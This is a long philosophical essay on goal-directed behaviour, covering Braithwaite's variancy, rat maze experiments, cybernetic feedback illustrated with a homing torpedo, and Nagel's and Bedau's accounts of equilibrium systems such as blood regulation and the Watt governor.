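R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, gave such a definition in chapter X of his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* counts him among the advocates of the deductive-nomological model, in which explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature and particular conditions. Braithwaite thought intentional action posed no special problem for this model, since an intention can be one of the causes of an act. He needed another account for behaviour that reaches an end when there is no intention, or when nobody knows whether there is one.

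Braithwaite began with a system, b, in an initial state, e. The field conditions, f, are everything in the system's surroundings that affects what happens in it during the period in question. He assumed that the system, its initial state and the field conditions together determine a causal chain, c, the series of events that then takes place in the system. For a given system and initial state, each set of field conditions therefore produces exactly one chain.

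Some of these chains finish in an event of a certain type, Γ, which is the goal. A chain attains the goal if its last event is of type Γ and no earlier event in it is. The variancy, φ, is the class of all the sets of field conditions that lead to the goal:

φ = {f : the chain that starts from e under f attains Γ}

For James's frog, b is the frog, e is its state at the bottom of the pail when it is short of breath, and Γ is taking a breath. The field conditions include the position of the jar. The variancy includes an open pail and a pail with a jar hanging to the left or right, but not a pail with a jar standing flat on the bottom. For a bubble that has just left the tube, the variancy includes the open pail but not the hanging jar.

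Braithwaite called behaviour plastic if its variancy has more than one member. This definition restates James's "fixed end, varying means" in terms of a class of conditions, without mentioning ideas or choices. It refers to the future only in the harmless sense that each chain has a last event.

Under this definition, field conditions include only what affects the chain. A shop in the next town doesn't affect a train, so the train isn't plastic merely because it reaches its station whether the shop is open or shut.

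Failed searches are harder to account for. A frog under a jar that stands flat on the bottom searches just as a frog under a hanging jar does, and it seems to be looking for air just as much. Yet its field conditions lie outside the variancy, and its causal chain never reaches the goal. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raises the same difficulty. The best reply is probably that the goal belongs to the frog's way of behaving rather than to the particular causal chain. Even when the frog fails, it would have reached the air from the same initial state under many other conditions. But then we have to say which conditions count, because almost any behaviour would lead to almost any result under some conditions.

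### When it is worth citing the end

Knowing a system's variancy, φ, helps an observer predict whether the system will reach its goal. Suppose the observer doesn't know exactly what conditions the system will meet, but can make a list, ψ, of the possible ones. If every member of ψ is also a member of φ, the system will reach the goal. The observer does not have to find out which conditions will occur, or work out the chain of events that will follow.

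To use a variancy in this way, someone has to know what is in it. Braithwaite said one can deduce this from causal laws or infer it from the conditions under which the same system, or others like it, reached the goal in the past. He thought a teleological explanation is worth having in the second case. Someone who knows the variancy only from past behaviour has no causal laws to work from, so "the frog will get to the air" may be the best prediction available. If the variancy was deduced from causal laws, those laws can already be used to explain the behaviour, and citing the end adds little.

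The variety of means also matters, because citing an end makes prediction easier only when the system reaches that end under many different conditions. If it did so under only one set of conditions, an observer would have to know that those conditions held before predicting anything. The prediction would then be an ordinary causal statement that those conditions produce that result.

An invented example shows how the two cases differ. A basin at the top of a garden is joined to a pond lower down by four covered channels, each with a gate that the gardener can open or close. Three of the channels run downhill all the way. The fourth rises 20 cm over a hump before it descends. The gardener either pours a few buckets of water into the basin, not enough to reach the top of the hump, or puts in a frog that heads for the pond. The four gates can be set in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns.

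| Open gates | Number of patterns | Patterns in which the water arrives | Patterns in which the frog arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one downhill channel, with the rising channel open or closed | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the rising channel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The water's variancy therefore has 14 members and the frog's has 15. Both are plastic by Braithwaite's definition, and a difference of one pattern in sixteen is a poor reason to say that the frog has a goal and the water has none.

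The numbers also depend on the garden. With ten channels, one of them rising, the water would arrive in 1,022 of the 1,024 patterns and the frog in 1,023. If three of the original four channels rose, the water would arrive in only 8 of the 16 patterns and the frog still in 15. The water and the frog are the same in all these gardens, so the size of the gap depends mostly on how someone dug the channels.

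The main difference between the two lists is how anyone could know them. A person with a spirit level could write out the water's 14 patterns before pouring any water. Water runs down an open slope and does not climb a hump by itself, so all that matters is whether a downhill gate is open. The person can use the same facts to predict which channels the water will use and, with a little more measuring, how soon it will arrive. Adding that the water is trying to reach the pond would not improve any of these predictions.

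Nobody could write out the frog's list in this way, because no measurement of the channels or the frog's legs shows that it will climb the hump when the other three gates are closed. It might turn back at the first closed gate or refuse to enter a dark channel. People expect it to arrive because they have watched this frog, or others, get past obstacles. Once they know that it arrives whenever there is a way through, the gardener need only tell them that one gate is open for them to predict that the frog will arrive, whichever gate it is, whereas the water will arrive in only three of those four cases.

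Suppose a less flexible frog always used the first channel and sat in the basin whenever that gate was closed. It would reach the pond in 8 of the 16 patterns, but the other three gates would have no effect on it, so Braithwaite's rule would exclude them from the field conditions. Its variancy would have one member, the first gate being open. "It goes down the first channel" would be enough to predict everything the frog does in the garden, and mentioning the pond would add almost nothing. For a flexible frog, a list of routes would have to cover each pattern and would be out of date as soon as the gardener dug a fifth channel, but "It goes to the pond" would still be a good guide to what the frog does.

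This is why descriptions by goals help most when behaviour is varied and flexible. A causal account gets longer as the routes become more numerous and less alike, while the statement of the end stays the same length. This comparison also improves on Russell's reason for not ascribing desire to rivers, which was that physics accounts for them. Physics accounts for all of a river's routes quickly and from a few facts, so a description by ends would not help.

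### Rats in a flooded maze

The frog in the garden is imaginary, but psychologists in the early twentieth century spent years testing what real rats can cope with on the way to food. Curtis (1936) recounts much of this work in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*. In 1907 John Watson showed that rats could learn a maze without sight, with little hearing or without smell. One rat without sight, smell or whiskers learned the maze with difficulty but eventually ran it perfectly. Watson concluded that rats rely mainly on kinaesthesis, the sense of the body's own movements. In the simplest version of this idea, the feeling of each movement triggers the next, and a trained rat has learned a chain of movements that happens to end at the food.

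A 1908 experiment by Harvey Carr and Watson seemed to support the idea. They taught rats a maze with long parallel alleys, then removed the middle section, which shortened every alley but kept the turns in the same order. The rats ran too far and hit the end walls, behaving more like James's iron filings than like Romeo.

If a rat learns a maze only as a chain of movements, making it move in a new way should break the chain. D. A. Macfarlane tested this in *The Rôle of Kinaesthesis in Maze Learning* (1930). He taught rats to swim through a flooded maze to reach food, then put in a floor beneath the surface so that they had to wade. The new footing disturbed the rats briefly, but they still took the correct turns and reached the food without relearning the maze. The experiment reverses Sommerhoff's hypothetical example of the rat and the flooded maze.

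Wading uses the legs differently from swimming and must feel different, so a fixed chain of swimming strokes cannot explain the result. But the rats may have learned a list of turns, such as left, right, left, which they could follow with any movement that carried them along. Their movements would then have varied along a fixed route. Romeo changes his route when he meets a wall, which Macfarlane's rats did not need to do. The result also does not settle whether the rats ran for the sake of the food, although Maier (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, concludes from experiments with different rewards that they did.

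To test the chain theory, Karl Lashley and his colleague Ball trained rats in a maze and cut tracts in the spinal cord that carry sensations of movement to the brain. Lashley (1929) admitted that if the rats lost the habit, that might help to establish the theory, but if they kept it, that would not disprove it, because a defender could always say that the cuts had missed the nerves that mattered. He argued that the theory would still become less probable the more feeling the rats lost without any effect on their running.

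The rats did keep the habit. Hunter (1929) accepted this but doubted that it refuted the theory. The maze was simple, with alternating right and left turns, so a little remaining sensation might have been enough for a rat to get through. The cuts might also have missed some of the relevant nerves, and the rats could have used other cues from the maze. These are fair objections to the surgery, but they have less force against Macfarlane, who left the nerves alone and changed the movements. His rats could also have used other cues, but that possibility supports the view that they had learned more than a chain of movements.

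Other experiments that Curtis describes show that the limits of a variancy can be odd. When Watson put trained rats into the maze at unfamiliar points, more than half immediately set off the right way. But when he rotated the whole maze 180 degrees, without changing any alley or corner, rats that could see had to relearn it. Stella Vincent taught rats a raised maze with side walls and then folded the walls down. Although the path was the same, the rats were as confused as if the maze were new to them.

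Carr turned a maze through 90, 180 and 270 degrees on successive days, and with repetition the rats got used to all the positions. When he then tried 45 degrees and the other angles in between, the rats were lost again. Someone who had watched them master four positions might reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted that they could manage any position. An observer who infers a variancy from past behaviour can make this kind of mistake. Braithwaite's account allows for this, because it holds that people learn the frog's 15 patterns, or the rat's four positions, by watching and may have to revise them.

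### Does purpose depend on ignorance?

If teleological explanation is useful only when nobody can deduce the behaviour from causal laws, purpose may seem to be a name for what people don't yet understand. A child who knows nothing about slopes could watch the garden for a month and learn that the water usually reaches the pond. A description by ends would be useful to the child but not to the gardener. It would be absurd to conclude that the water has a goal until the child learns about slopes.

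Braithwaite's account does not lead to that conclusion, because it separates what a system does from what people know about it. The frog's variancy has 15 members whether or not anybody is watching, just as the water's has 14. Knowledge affects only whether it is worth explaining the behaviour by its end. As with Babcock's microbes, a full causal account of the frog would leave its behaviour unchanged.

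Bedau gives reasons for keeping these questions apart in his reply to a different proposal, that a plastic and persistent system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. He objects that undiscovered living things surely have goals that nobody takes an interest in. And caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. Both points also apply to ignorance. An undiscovered frog looks for air although nobody has tried and failed to explain it, and being unable to explain the marble's behaviour does not give it a goal.

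With this defence, Braithwaite has told us when to talk about goals but not what the frog has that the water lacks. If the variancy is the part that does not depend on observers, the water has one too. His test for when such talk is worthwhile is also too broad. For many centuries, smiths knew only from experience that iron rusts in rain, in sea water and in a damp cellar, and they could not have deduced it from any law. By Braithwaite's standard, explaining rust by its end should have been worthwhile, but a smith would have learned nothing more from "the iron is trying to rust" than from "iron rusts in the wet".

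The frog gets over the hump by climbing and through a flooded channel by swimming. The movements differ, but both bring it to the pond. A physiologist who knew all the laws governing the frog's nerves and muscles would still need a separate derivation for each, and could go through them all without noticing that they end in the same place. That they do is a fact about the frog, and Dennett's point about real patterns in human behaviour applies to it. Iron, by contrast, rusts by much the same chemical reaction in the rain and in the cellar, so a chemist who has described the reaction has not missed a further pattern of this kind.

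## A torpedo that follows its target

One simple design of homing torpedo has a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) on each side of the nose. When the noise of a ship's propellers is louder on the left, a motor turns the rudder to the left until the noise is equal on both sides. If the ship turns away, the torpedo turns after it. If the frog and the torpedo share something that water lacks, the torpedo's engineers should be able to point to it.

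In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought that purposeful behaviour was behaviour controlled by error. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that would use an enemy aircraft's track to predict where the aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing a gap, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. Engineers had long used the same principle in thermostats and steam engines. The new step was to apply it to animals and deliberate human action as well.

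### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and his co-authors classified a thing's behaviour by looking at it from outside. Its output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. They left its internal structure to what they called functional study. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they divided behaviour four times, each time keeping one side for the next division.

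| Division | What decides it | Example on the side they kept | Example on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the thing is the source of the energy in its output | A homing torpedo | A thrown stone |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A homing torpedo | A roulette wheel |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on | A machine that steers by a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
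| Predictive or not | Whether the behaviour anticipates where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba moving towards a source |

An active object may have received its energy from elsewhere, as a battery does, but the input that triggers its behaviour must not directly power that behaviour. A thrown stone counts as passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it only controls energy that stays in the air around it.

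The 1943 paper doesn't discuss rivers, but its definitions seem to make a river passive, since gravity drives the flow and the river has no energy supply of its own. If so, the paper's first division rules out water before the question of a goal comes up. But it also rules out the soaring bird, and a hawk that soars over a field in search of mice plainly has a goal. Being passive is therefore a poor reason for denying that something is purposive.

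The second division depends on what counts as a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which a thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship. They admitted that it was vague to call an act purposeful if one "may" interpret it as directed to a goal, but defended the idea by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract in which order. When a physiologist stimulates the motor area of the brain, the muscles move, but the movement is not voluntary. They suggested that the stimulation triggers the output without triggering a purpose. Even if they were right about people, this does little to remove the vagueness for machines, because a torpedo does not make decisions.

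Their examples are more helpful. A roulette wheel is not purposive, because its makers design it to favour no pocket. The ball comes to rest in one, but nothing in the wheel directs it to that one. A clock is orderly, and its maker had a purpose, but its movement has no final condition, since the hands reach twelve and carry on. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. The torpedo is purposive because its own mechanism directs it to the ship. So the test is what the machine does when it runs, whatever purpose someone built it for.

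The gun is harder to exclude than it looks, because the third division allows some purposeful behaviour to happen without feedback while it is under way. A snake sees a frog before striking, but the strike is too fast for a nerve signal to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues also mention a machine that is set to hit a shining object but cannot detect light. They held that every purposeful act needs signals from its goal at some time, yet this machine never receives any. The person who set it did, just as a gunner sees the target before firing, so the machine seems to belong with the gun.

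### Correcting an error

In a broad sense, feedback means that part of a device's output returns to it as input. The feedback is positive if it adds to what the device is already doing. When a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, for example, the sound loops between them and grows into a howl. Negative feedback works to reduce the error, which is the gap between the present state and the goal state. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses "feedback" only for the negative kind, and reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that has it.

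*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains negative feedback with a toilet tank. A float on the water controls the valve that lets water in. After a flush, the float sinks and opens the valve, and the incoming water raises the float until the valve closes. The float both responds to the water level and controls it. Unlike the U-tube, the tank returns to its old level a few seconds after someone takes out a cupful, and that level can be changed by adjusting the float.

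A torpedo has to correct its heading, and how well it does so depends on how strongly it reacts. Suppose it is pointing 40 degrees to the right of a distant ship. At each correction it measures the error and turns back by that error multiplied by a fixed number, the gain. This leaves

new error = old error × (1 − gain)

A negative error means that the torpedo now points to the left of the ship.

| Gain | Error at the start | After one correction | After two | After three |
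|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40° | 20° | 10° | 5° |
| 1 | 40° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 1.5 | 40° | −20° | 10° | −5° |
| 2 | 40° | −40° | 40° | −40° |
| 2.2 | 40° | −48° | 57.6° | −69.1° |

With a gain of 0.5, the torpedo turns gradually toward the ship without overshooting. With a gain of 1.5, it overshoots each time, but by less and less. The error shrinks whenever the gain is between 0 and 2. With a gain of 2.2, each correction turns the torpedo in the right direction, but so far that the error grows. After the fifth correction, the torpedo points almost 100 degrees away from the ship, so it moves away and misses.

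A slow reaction can have the same effect as a strong one. Suppose the rudder turns the torpedo, each second, by 1.1 degrees for every degree of error in the last measurement. If the torpedo measures once a second, the gain is 1.1, and an error of 40 degrees becomes −4 and then 0.4. If it measures only every two seconds, the rudder acts on each measurement for twice as long, so the gain is 2.2 and the torpedo misses. A correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the torpedo the way it is already going, which Rosenblueth and colleagues described as negative feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies.

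The water in the U-tube behaves like a torpedo with a gain between 1 and 2. The water's swings can't grow, because nothing replaces the energy it loses to friction, whereas a torpedo's engine supplies the energy when its swings grow.

The three authors noticed that people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, make a similar mistake. These patients show no obvious disorder when sitting still, but when they try to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, they move it in swings that get wider as the glass comes closer, until the water spills. Wiener later called the condition "purpose tremor" in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). The authors found the likeness to a machine with badly damped feedback so vivid that they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

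This was a guess based on a resemblance, and their paper gives no measurements of the patients' swings or nerve delays. The comparison is still useful because it shows how to recognise a goal that is never reached. The patient is obviously trying to drink, although the glass never gets to the mouth. The goal shows in the corrections, each of which responds to the distance between the glass and the mouth. Somebody who looked only at where the water ended up would conclude that the patient was trying to pour it into their lap.

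### Aiming ahead

Feedback works better still if the machine can anticipate its target, and this ability is the basis of the fourth division. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, but there is no evidence that an amoeba allows for the movement of the source it follows.

Imagine that a ship is 1,000 metres due north of a torpedo and sailing east at 10 metres a second, while the torpedo travels at 20 metres a second. If the torpedo always points straight at the ship, it follows a curve and catches the ship after 67 seconds and 1,333 metres. If it instead holds a course 30 degrees east of north, it meets the ship after 58 seconds and 1,155 metres. The second torpedo never points at the ship, so an observer who took a thing's goal to be whatever it heads straight for would be wrong about the torpedo's goal.

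Predictions differ in order, depending on how many paths must be predicted. The cat predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a running animal has to predict both the animal's path and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the senses limit what an animal can predict. In their view, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can learn only distance from smell. They thought the nervous system also sets a limit, and speculated that people may differ from other mammals partly in being able to make predictions of much higher order.

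They found the same broad classes of behaviour in animals and machines, though the materials differ greatly, with proteins in animals and mostly metal in machines. They also thought purpose was compatible with determinism. Even if a torpedo's circuits determine every turn of its rudder, the turns still correct an error. They set aside the question of final causes and argued that people had rejected purpose along with the idea that causes can come after their effects.

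### Taylor's objections and the reply

Seven years later, after *Cybernetics* had made these ideas famous, the American philosopher Richard Taylor examined the definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He pointed out that a still object "behaves" if the things around it move. A milestone beside a busy road changes its position relative to every passing car. This is a minor problem, since the milestone supplies none of the energy and is excluded as passive, but it shows how much the definitions rely on the first division, between active and passive behaviour, to rule out such cases.

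Taylor's complaint about the word "correlation" is more fundamental. The 1943 paper uses the word once, in defining a goal, and does not explain it. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, nearly anything reaches a goal. A roulette ball that stops in pocket 17 has a definite position relative to that pocket, as does a car relative to the ditch it rolls into.

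Taylor also thought it hard to identify the goal of any lifeless thing without bringing in what some person wants. A torpedo hits a ship, explodes, and ends up in pieces on the seabed, yet everyone says its goal was the ship, perhaps only because a navy wanted the ship sunk. This objection can be answered, because the ship's bearing governs the rudder all the way in and the position of the seabed does not. Someone who knew nothing about navies could discover this by moving the ship and watching the torpedo turn.

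That answer relies on feedback, so it matters how narrowly we define it. In Taylor's paraphrase, a thing is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour indirectly act back on it and oppose what it is doing. The U-tube seems to fit, since the taller column pushes back. The original definition is stricter, because it requires an error in relation to a goal and signals that carry information about it. The U-tube does not meet this definition, because the weight of a column of water is not a signal about anything.

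Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper, and they listed what he had attacked: their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their idea of the vague as opposed to the general, their use of "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

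*The Engineering of Purpose* opens with the best-known passage of the reply. In it, a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, guided the car.

There may be very little difference when it comes to predicting where the car will go. *Traffic Dynamics* reports measurements in which a driver's acceleration was proportional to the difference in speed between their car and the one in front about a second and a half earlier, with a constant of about 0.37 per second. If the car in front is going 2 metres a second faster, the driver behind accelerates at about 0.7 metres per second squared, after the delay. An engineer could build a box that obeyed the same rule. The drivers also share the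 torpedo's weakness. In theory, a long line of cars becomes unstable when the delay multiplied by the constant is more than 0.5, and for these drivers the product is about 0.56.

Taylor could accept all this and still deny that the box has a purpose. The driver hates the man, or is being paid to kill him, and would probably brake if he saw that he had the wrong man. An analysis of the car's movements leaves this out. The reply works only if one can find purpose in the movements, which was the point in dispute. But it does challenge Taylor to explain what the driver adds.

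He accepted their rebuke for offering no account of his own, and gave one in terms of belief and desire. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. This makes the account more plausible for people, who do many purposeful things without thinking, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If the man can have a belief about the chair without thinking about it, someone could say that the torpedo believes the noise comes from a ship.

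Taylor also noticed that Perry had discussed nearly the same theory in 1917, including the thermostat example, which Perry did not consider fully purposive.

### When there is no target

Scheffler's example of a cat at an empty mousehole is a more serious problem for the 1943 account than anything about the word "correlation". If purposeful behaviour needs signals from its goal, the goal must exist. But the cat is waiting for a mouse even though there is none in the hole for it to hear or smell, and no distance between cat and mouse for it to reduce. A torpedo in an empty sea is in a similar position.

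One way out is to say that, although there is no ship, the torpedo would turn left if there were one to the left. This seems true, and it explains how a torpedo can be a homing torpedo before anyone launches it. But the torpedo would also turn towards a noisemaker that a ship was towing as a decoy. Together, these two responses suggest that its goal is noise, whereas the navy would say that its goal is the ship and that a torpedo which hits the decoy has failed. Nothing in the torpedo marks hitting the decoy as a failure, since the noise was equal on both sides right up to the end. The case raises again both Scheffler's problem of the mouse and the bird and Taylor's suspicion that people supply the goal.

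Another way out is to look for the goal inside the machine. When a driver sets a cruise control to 100 kilometres an hour, the car stores that number and compares its present speed with it. The signals come from the car's actual speed, since a speed it has not reached can't produce any. The goal is the stored setting, which exists whether or not the car ever reaches that speed. So "signals from the goal" fits a torpedo chasing a ship better than a cruise control or a thermostat. *The Things We Do* makes a related criticism, that the early work on self-regulation had still not made clear how a system can represent a purpose or where the purpose comes from.

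The torpedo also has an inner setting of this kind, a zero difference in loudness between its two hydrophones. The setting is present even in an empty sea, but it concerns only loudness and does not refer to ships.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield placed the goal inside the system in a stronger sense. On his view, as Okasha reports it, the core idea of goal-directedness is wanting to achieve something, and a broader idea covers any process that results from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. The cat is then an easy case, because it wants a mouse. It can want one even when there are none, and wanting a mouse rather than a bird makes the mouse its goal, even if it would crouch the same way for either.

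The torpedo can qualify only under the broader idea, and whether it does may depend on its design. Suppose one torpedo steers when it picks up noise and otherwise runs straight, while another circles whenever it loses the noise, until it finds it again. Something in the second torpedo persists while the target is missing and keeps it searching, somewhat as hunger keeps a dog searching. The first has nothing similar, because its wiring for responding to noise does nothing in silence. The resemblance between the second torpedo and the dog is still slight, since hunger also affects what the dog learns and can give way to fear.

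Nagel raised his tadpole objection against Woodfield's account, which he thought also failed for the parts of organisms and for lifeless systems. Okasha agrees that a tadpole's development is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. But he adds that a wider implication of Woodfield's view may still be true, that biologists who attribute goals are to some extent describing nature on the model of human beings. Woodfield could accept that the tadpole fails the test and conclude that it has a goal only figuratively.

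That reply has a drawback, because many biologists regard development as one of the clearest examples of a goal-directed process. For machines, the more serious weakness is that the phrase "suitably analogous" is vague. Unless we specify which similarities to wanting matter, two people can agree on every detail of a torpedo's circuits and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

### Steering by a signal and falling down a slope

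The simplest homing torpedo can seem to work like a stream. It turns towards the louder side, as water moves down the steeper slope. In both cases the conditions at one place determine what happens next, and neither the torpedo nor the water contains any record of where it is going. Perhaps the only difference is that the torpedo carries fuel.

Carrying its own fuel can't be what makes a torpedo's behaviour purposive. A bomb with no engine could glide down from an aircraft, using fins to steer towards the noise or heat of a ship. Gravity would power its descent, as it powers a river's, but the bomb would still home on the ship as the torpedo does. A torpedo with a jammed rudder has plenty of fuel but goes straight past the ship.

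Unlike a river, the torpedo has a link between a signal and a response that someone could change. The sound that reaches a hydrophone has far less than a thousandth of a watt of power, while the motor uses thousands of watts, so the sound does not push the torpedo. If a mechanic swaps the wires from the two hydrophones, the gain becomes negative and the torpedo turns away from the louder side. With a gain of −0.5, an error of 40 degrees grows to 60 and then to 90, and the torpedo eventually runs away from the ship, although its fuel and the noise in the water are the same. A stream cannot be made to run uphill in this way because there is nothing between the slope and the water to change.

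The two torpedoes also bear on McShea and Babcock's theory that goal-directedness is direction by a surrounding field. Both torpedoes are in the same field of sound, but one approaches the ship and the other moves away, so we have to look inside a torpedo to know which it will do.

The magnetic field itself turns a compass needle, whereas the torpedo's rudder needs a motor with its own supply of energy to respond to the ship's noise. The argument needs this distinction because reversing the needle's magnetism makes it turn the opposite way in the same field, much as the torpedo does after the mechanic's visit. So energy matters after all, but for the steering rather than the journey. Perry's requirement of a reserve that a disturbance merely releases fits this distinction better than the 1943 division into active and passive.

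This gives the torpedo an ability that water lacks, but the torpedo still can't find its way around an obstacle as the frog can. Navies used to hang steel nets around ships at anchor. Sound passes through a net, so a torpedo that steers only by loudness runs into it and keeps pushing, like James's iron filings against the card. The ship may be 10 metres away, with a clear passage under the net, but to reach the passage the torpedo would have to turn away from the louder side for a while, which it can't do with only two hydrophones and a rudder.

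## Blood kept in balance and a marble in a bowl

If someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl and lets go, it rolls down, overshoots, and comes to rest at the bottom after a few swings. If someone quickly drinks a litre of water, their blood becomes more dilute, their kidneys produce a lot of pale urine, and their blood returns to its usual concentration after about three hours. Both systems can return to a steady state from many starting points, yet most people would call only the body goal-directed.

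Blood kept in balance and a marble in a bowl have no ship to chase, as the torpedo does, or jar to get round, as the frog does, so they lack much of what made those two look purposive. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in much the same position as a puddle in a hollow, so a condition that excludes the marble should exclude the puddle too.

Bedau calls anything that tends towards a steady state an equilibrium system. He calls the search for a condition that excludes systems without goals "the equilibrium problem". Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, calls much the same difficulty the problem of vacuousness. If returning to a steady state were enough for having a goal, a stretched piece of elastic that springs back would have one, and so would almost everything else.

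### What the body keeps steady

Nagel's main example was the blood, for which he simplified an account by the physiologist Walter Cannon. In Bedau's even simpler version, the blood of mammals stays at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both organs change their rates, and the percentage returns to about 90.

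The figure of 90% is roughly right for plasma, the liquid part of the blood, but whole blood is nearer 80% water. Muscles hold a large share of the body's water, but they don't release it on demand. Water moves in and out of their cells by osmosis, towards whichever side has more dissolved material, and this reduces any change in the blood. In this respect the muscles are more like the second arm of the U-tube than like an organ serving a purpose.

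The body regulates the concentration of dissolved material in the blood, chiefly salt, rather than the percentage of water. Certain brain cells respond to this concentration. When it rises by 1 or 2%, the brain releases more vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys return water to the blood instead of excreting it as urine. The person also becomes thirsty. When the concentration falls, the brain releases less vasopressin and the kidneys excrete more water. The kidneys can save water but can't replace it, so a person who has lost a lot has to drink.

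A very salty meal shows that the percentage and the concentration are different goals. The salt stays mostly outside the cells and draws water out of them into the blood. This water dilutes the plasma proteins, so until the person drinks, their plasma contains a slightly higher percentage of water than before. The kidneys still hold on to water, and the person gets thirsty. If the body were holding the percentage steady, the kidneys would get rid of water instead.

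Garson uses the 90% figure to show that nobody has to choose a system's goal arbitrarily, because it follows from the definition of a goal and some elementary physiology. He seems right that experiments can identify the goal. But in ordinary life the percentage and the concentration both stay nearly constant, so someone who only watches the blood can easily pick the wrong one as the goal. Telling which is the goal requires a disturbance that moves them in opposite directions, much as artificial light separates the plankton's goal from its benefit.

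The argument about the marble mostly holds after the correction. It requires a bodily system that returns to a steady state in more than one way, and the real system does this by changing the urine or by making the person drink. Only the step about whether the organs work together depends on what Nagel said about the muscles.

### Independent variables and the Watt governor

Sommerhoff proposed the system-property view in 1950, and Nagel developed it in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and his 1977 lectures. Bedau restates plasticity and persistence in terms of deflecting forces, which push a system away from its steady state, and restoring forces, which push it back.

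Nagel knew that the marble passes both tests, but he was unwilling to count every equilibrium system as goal-directed. Bedau adds that if every such system counted, a faulty regulator would be directed to the wrong goal. For example, a broken thermostat that held a house at 35°C would have that temperature as its goal, and nobody could say it was failing.

Nagel therefore took a third condition from Sommerhoff, which he called independence or orthogonality. Within limits, each variable that governs the system must be able to have any value at a given moment, whatever values the other variables have at the same time. Patrick Suppes, in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), calls this requirement reasonable and applies it to the variables' normal range. Okasha finds it "somewhat obscure", though it is clear enough that the condition is meant to exclude things like the marble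 that simply follow a physical law.

Suppose someone uses a finger to hold a 5-gram marble still where the side of the bowl slopes at 30 degrees. Gravity pulls the marble down the slope with a force of about 0.025 newtons, so the finger must push it up the slope with the same force. If either force changed while the other stayed the same, the marble would move.

Nagel's example of a system with independent variables was the Watt governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms move a linkage that partly closes the steam valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. Arms 30 cm long hang at about 34 degrees to the spindle at 60 turns a minute and about 52 degrees at 70, so a modest increase in speed moves the linkage a long way.

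If a mechanic disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed while the arms hang at any angle. When the mechanic reconnects it, each steady speed goes with one angle, and each angle with one setting of the valve. The machine's construction links these variables, which the laws of nature alone would leave independent.

In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Suppes explains that Nagel meant variables that no *known* law connects. Nagel accepted that the condition therefore depends on the state of science. He said that if physicists counted the link between governor and engine among the laws of nature, the engine would no longer be goal-directed. Like Russell's view of rivers, this is hard to accept because reclassifying a fact about an engine would not change how the engine runs.

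### Six readings and their counterexamples

Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent of which. Bedau considers five possible readings and then a different proposal, based on an idea of the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, which replaces independence with complexity. He tests them mainly on the blood and a series of peculiar pendulums.

| What the condition requires | What it wrongly lets in | Does Nagel's blood system pass? |
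|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables of any kind | A pendulum on a rubber band, or one under a balloon | Yes |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum above a magnet | Yes |
| Independent restoring forces that work together | Certain more complex equilibrium systems | No |
| Deflecting forces independent of restoring forces | None of the pendulums | No |
| The same, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | The marble in the bowl | Yes |
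| No simple, direct causal link between deflecting and restoring forces | A very complicated pendulum | Yes |

Requiring two independent variables of any kind excludes the marble and a textbook pendulum, because gravity alone governs them, but it admits other pendulums that have no goal either. If the bob hangs from a rubber band, the band's length varies with air temperature, which cannot be calculated from gravity. If the pendulum hangs under a drifting balloon, gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises, and the balloon's height depends on air pressure. Most real pendulums would also meet the requirement, since wear and air resistance affect them.

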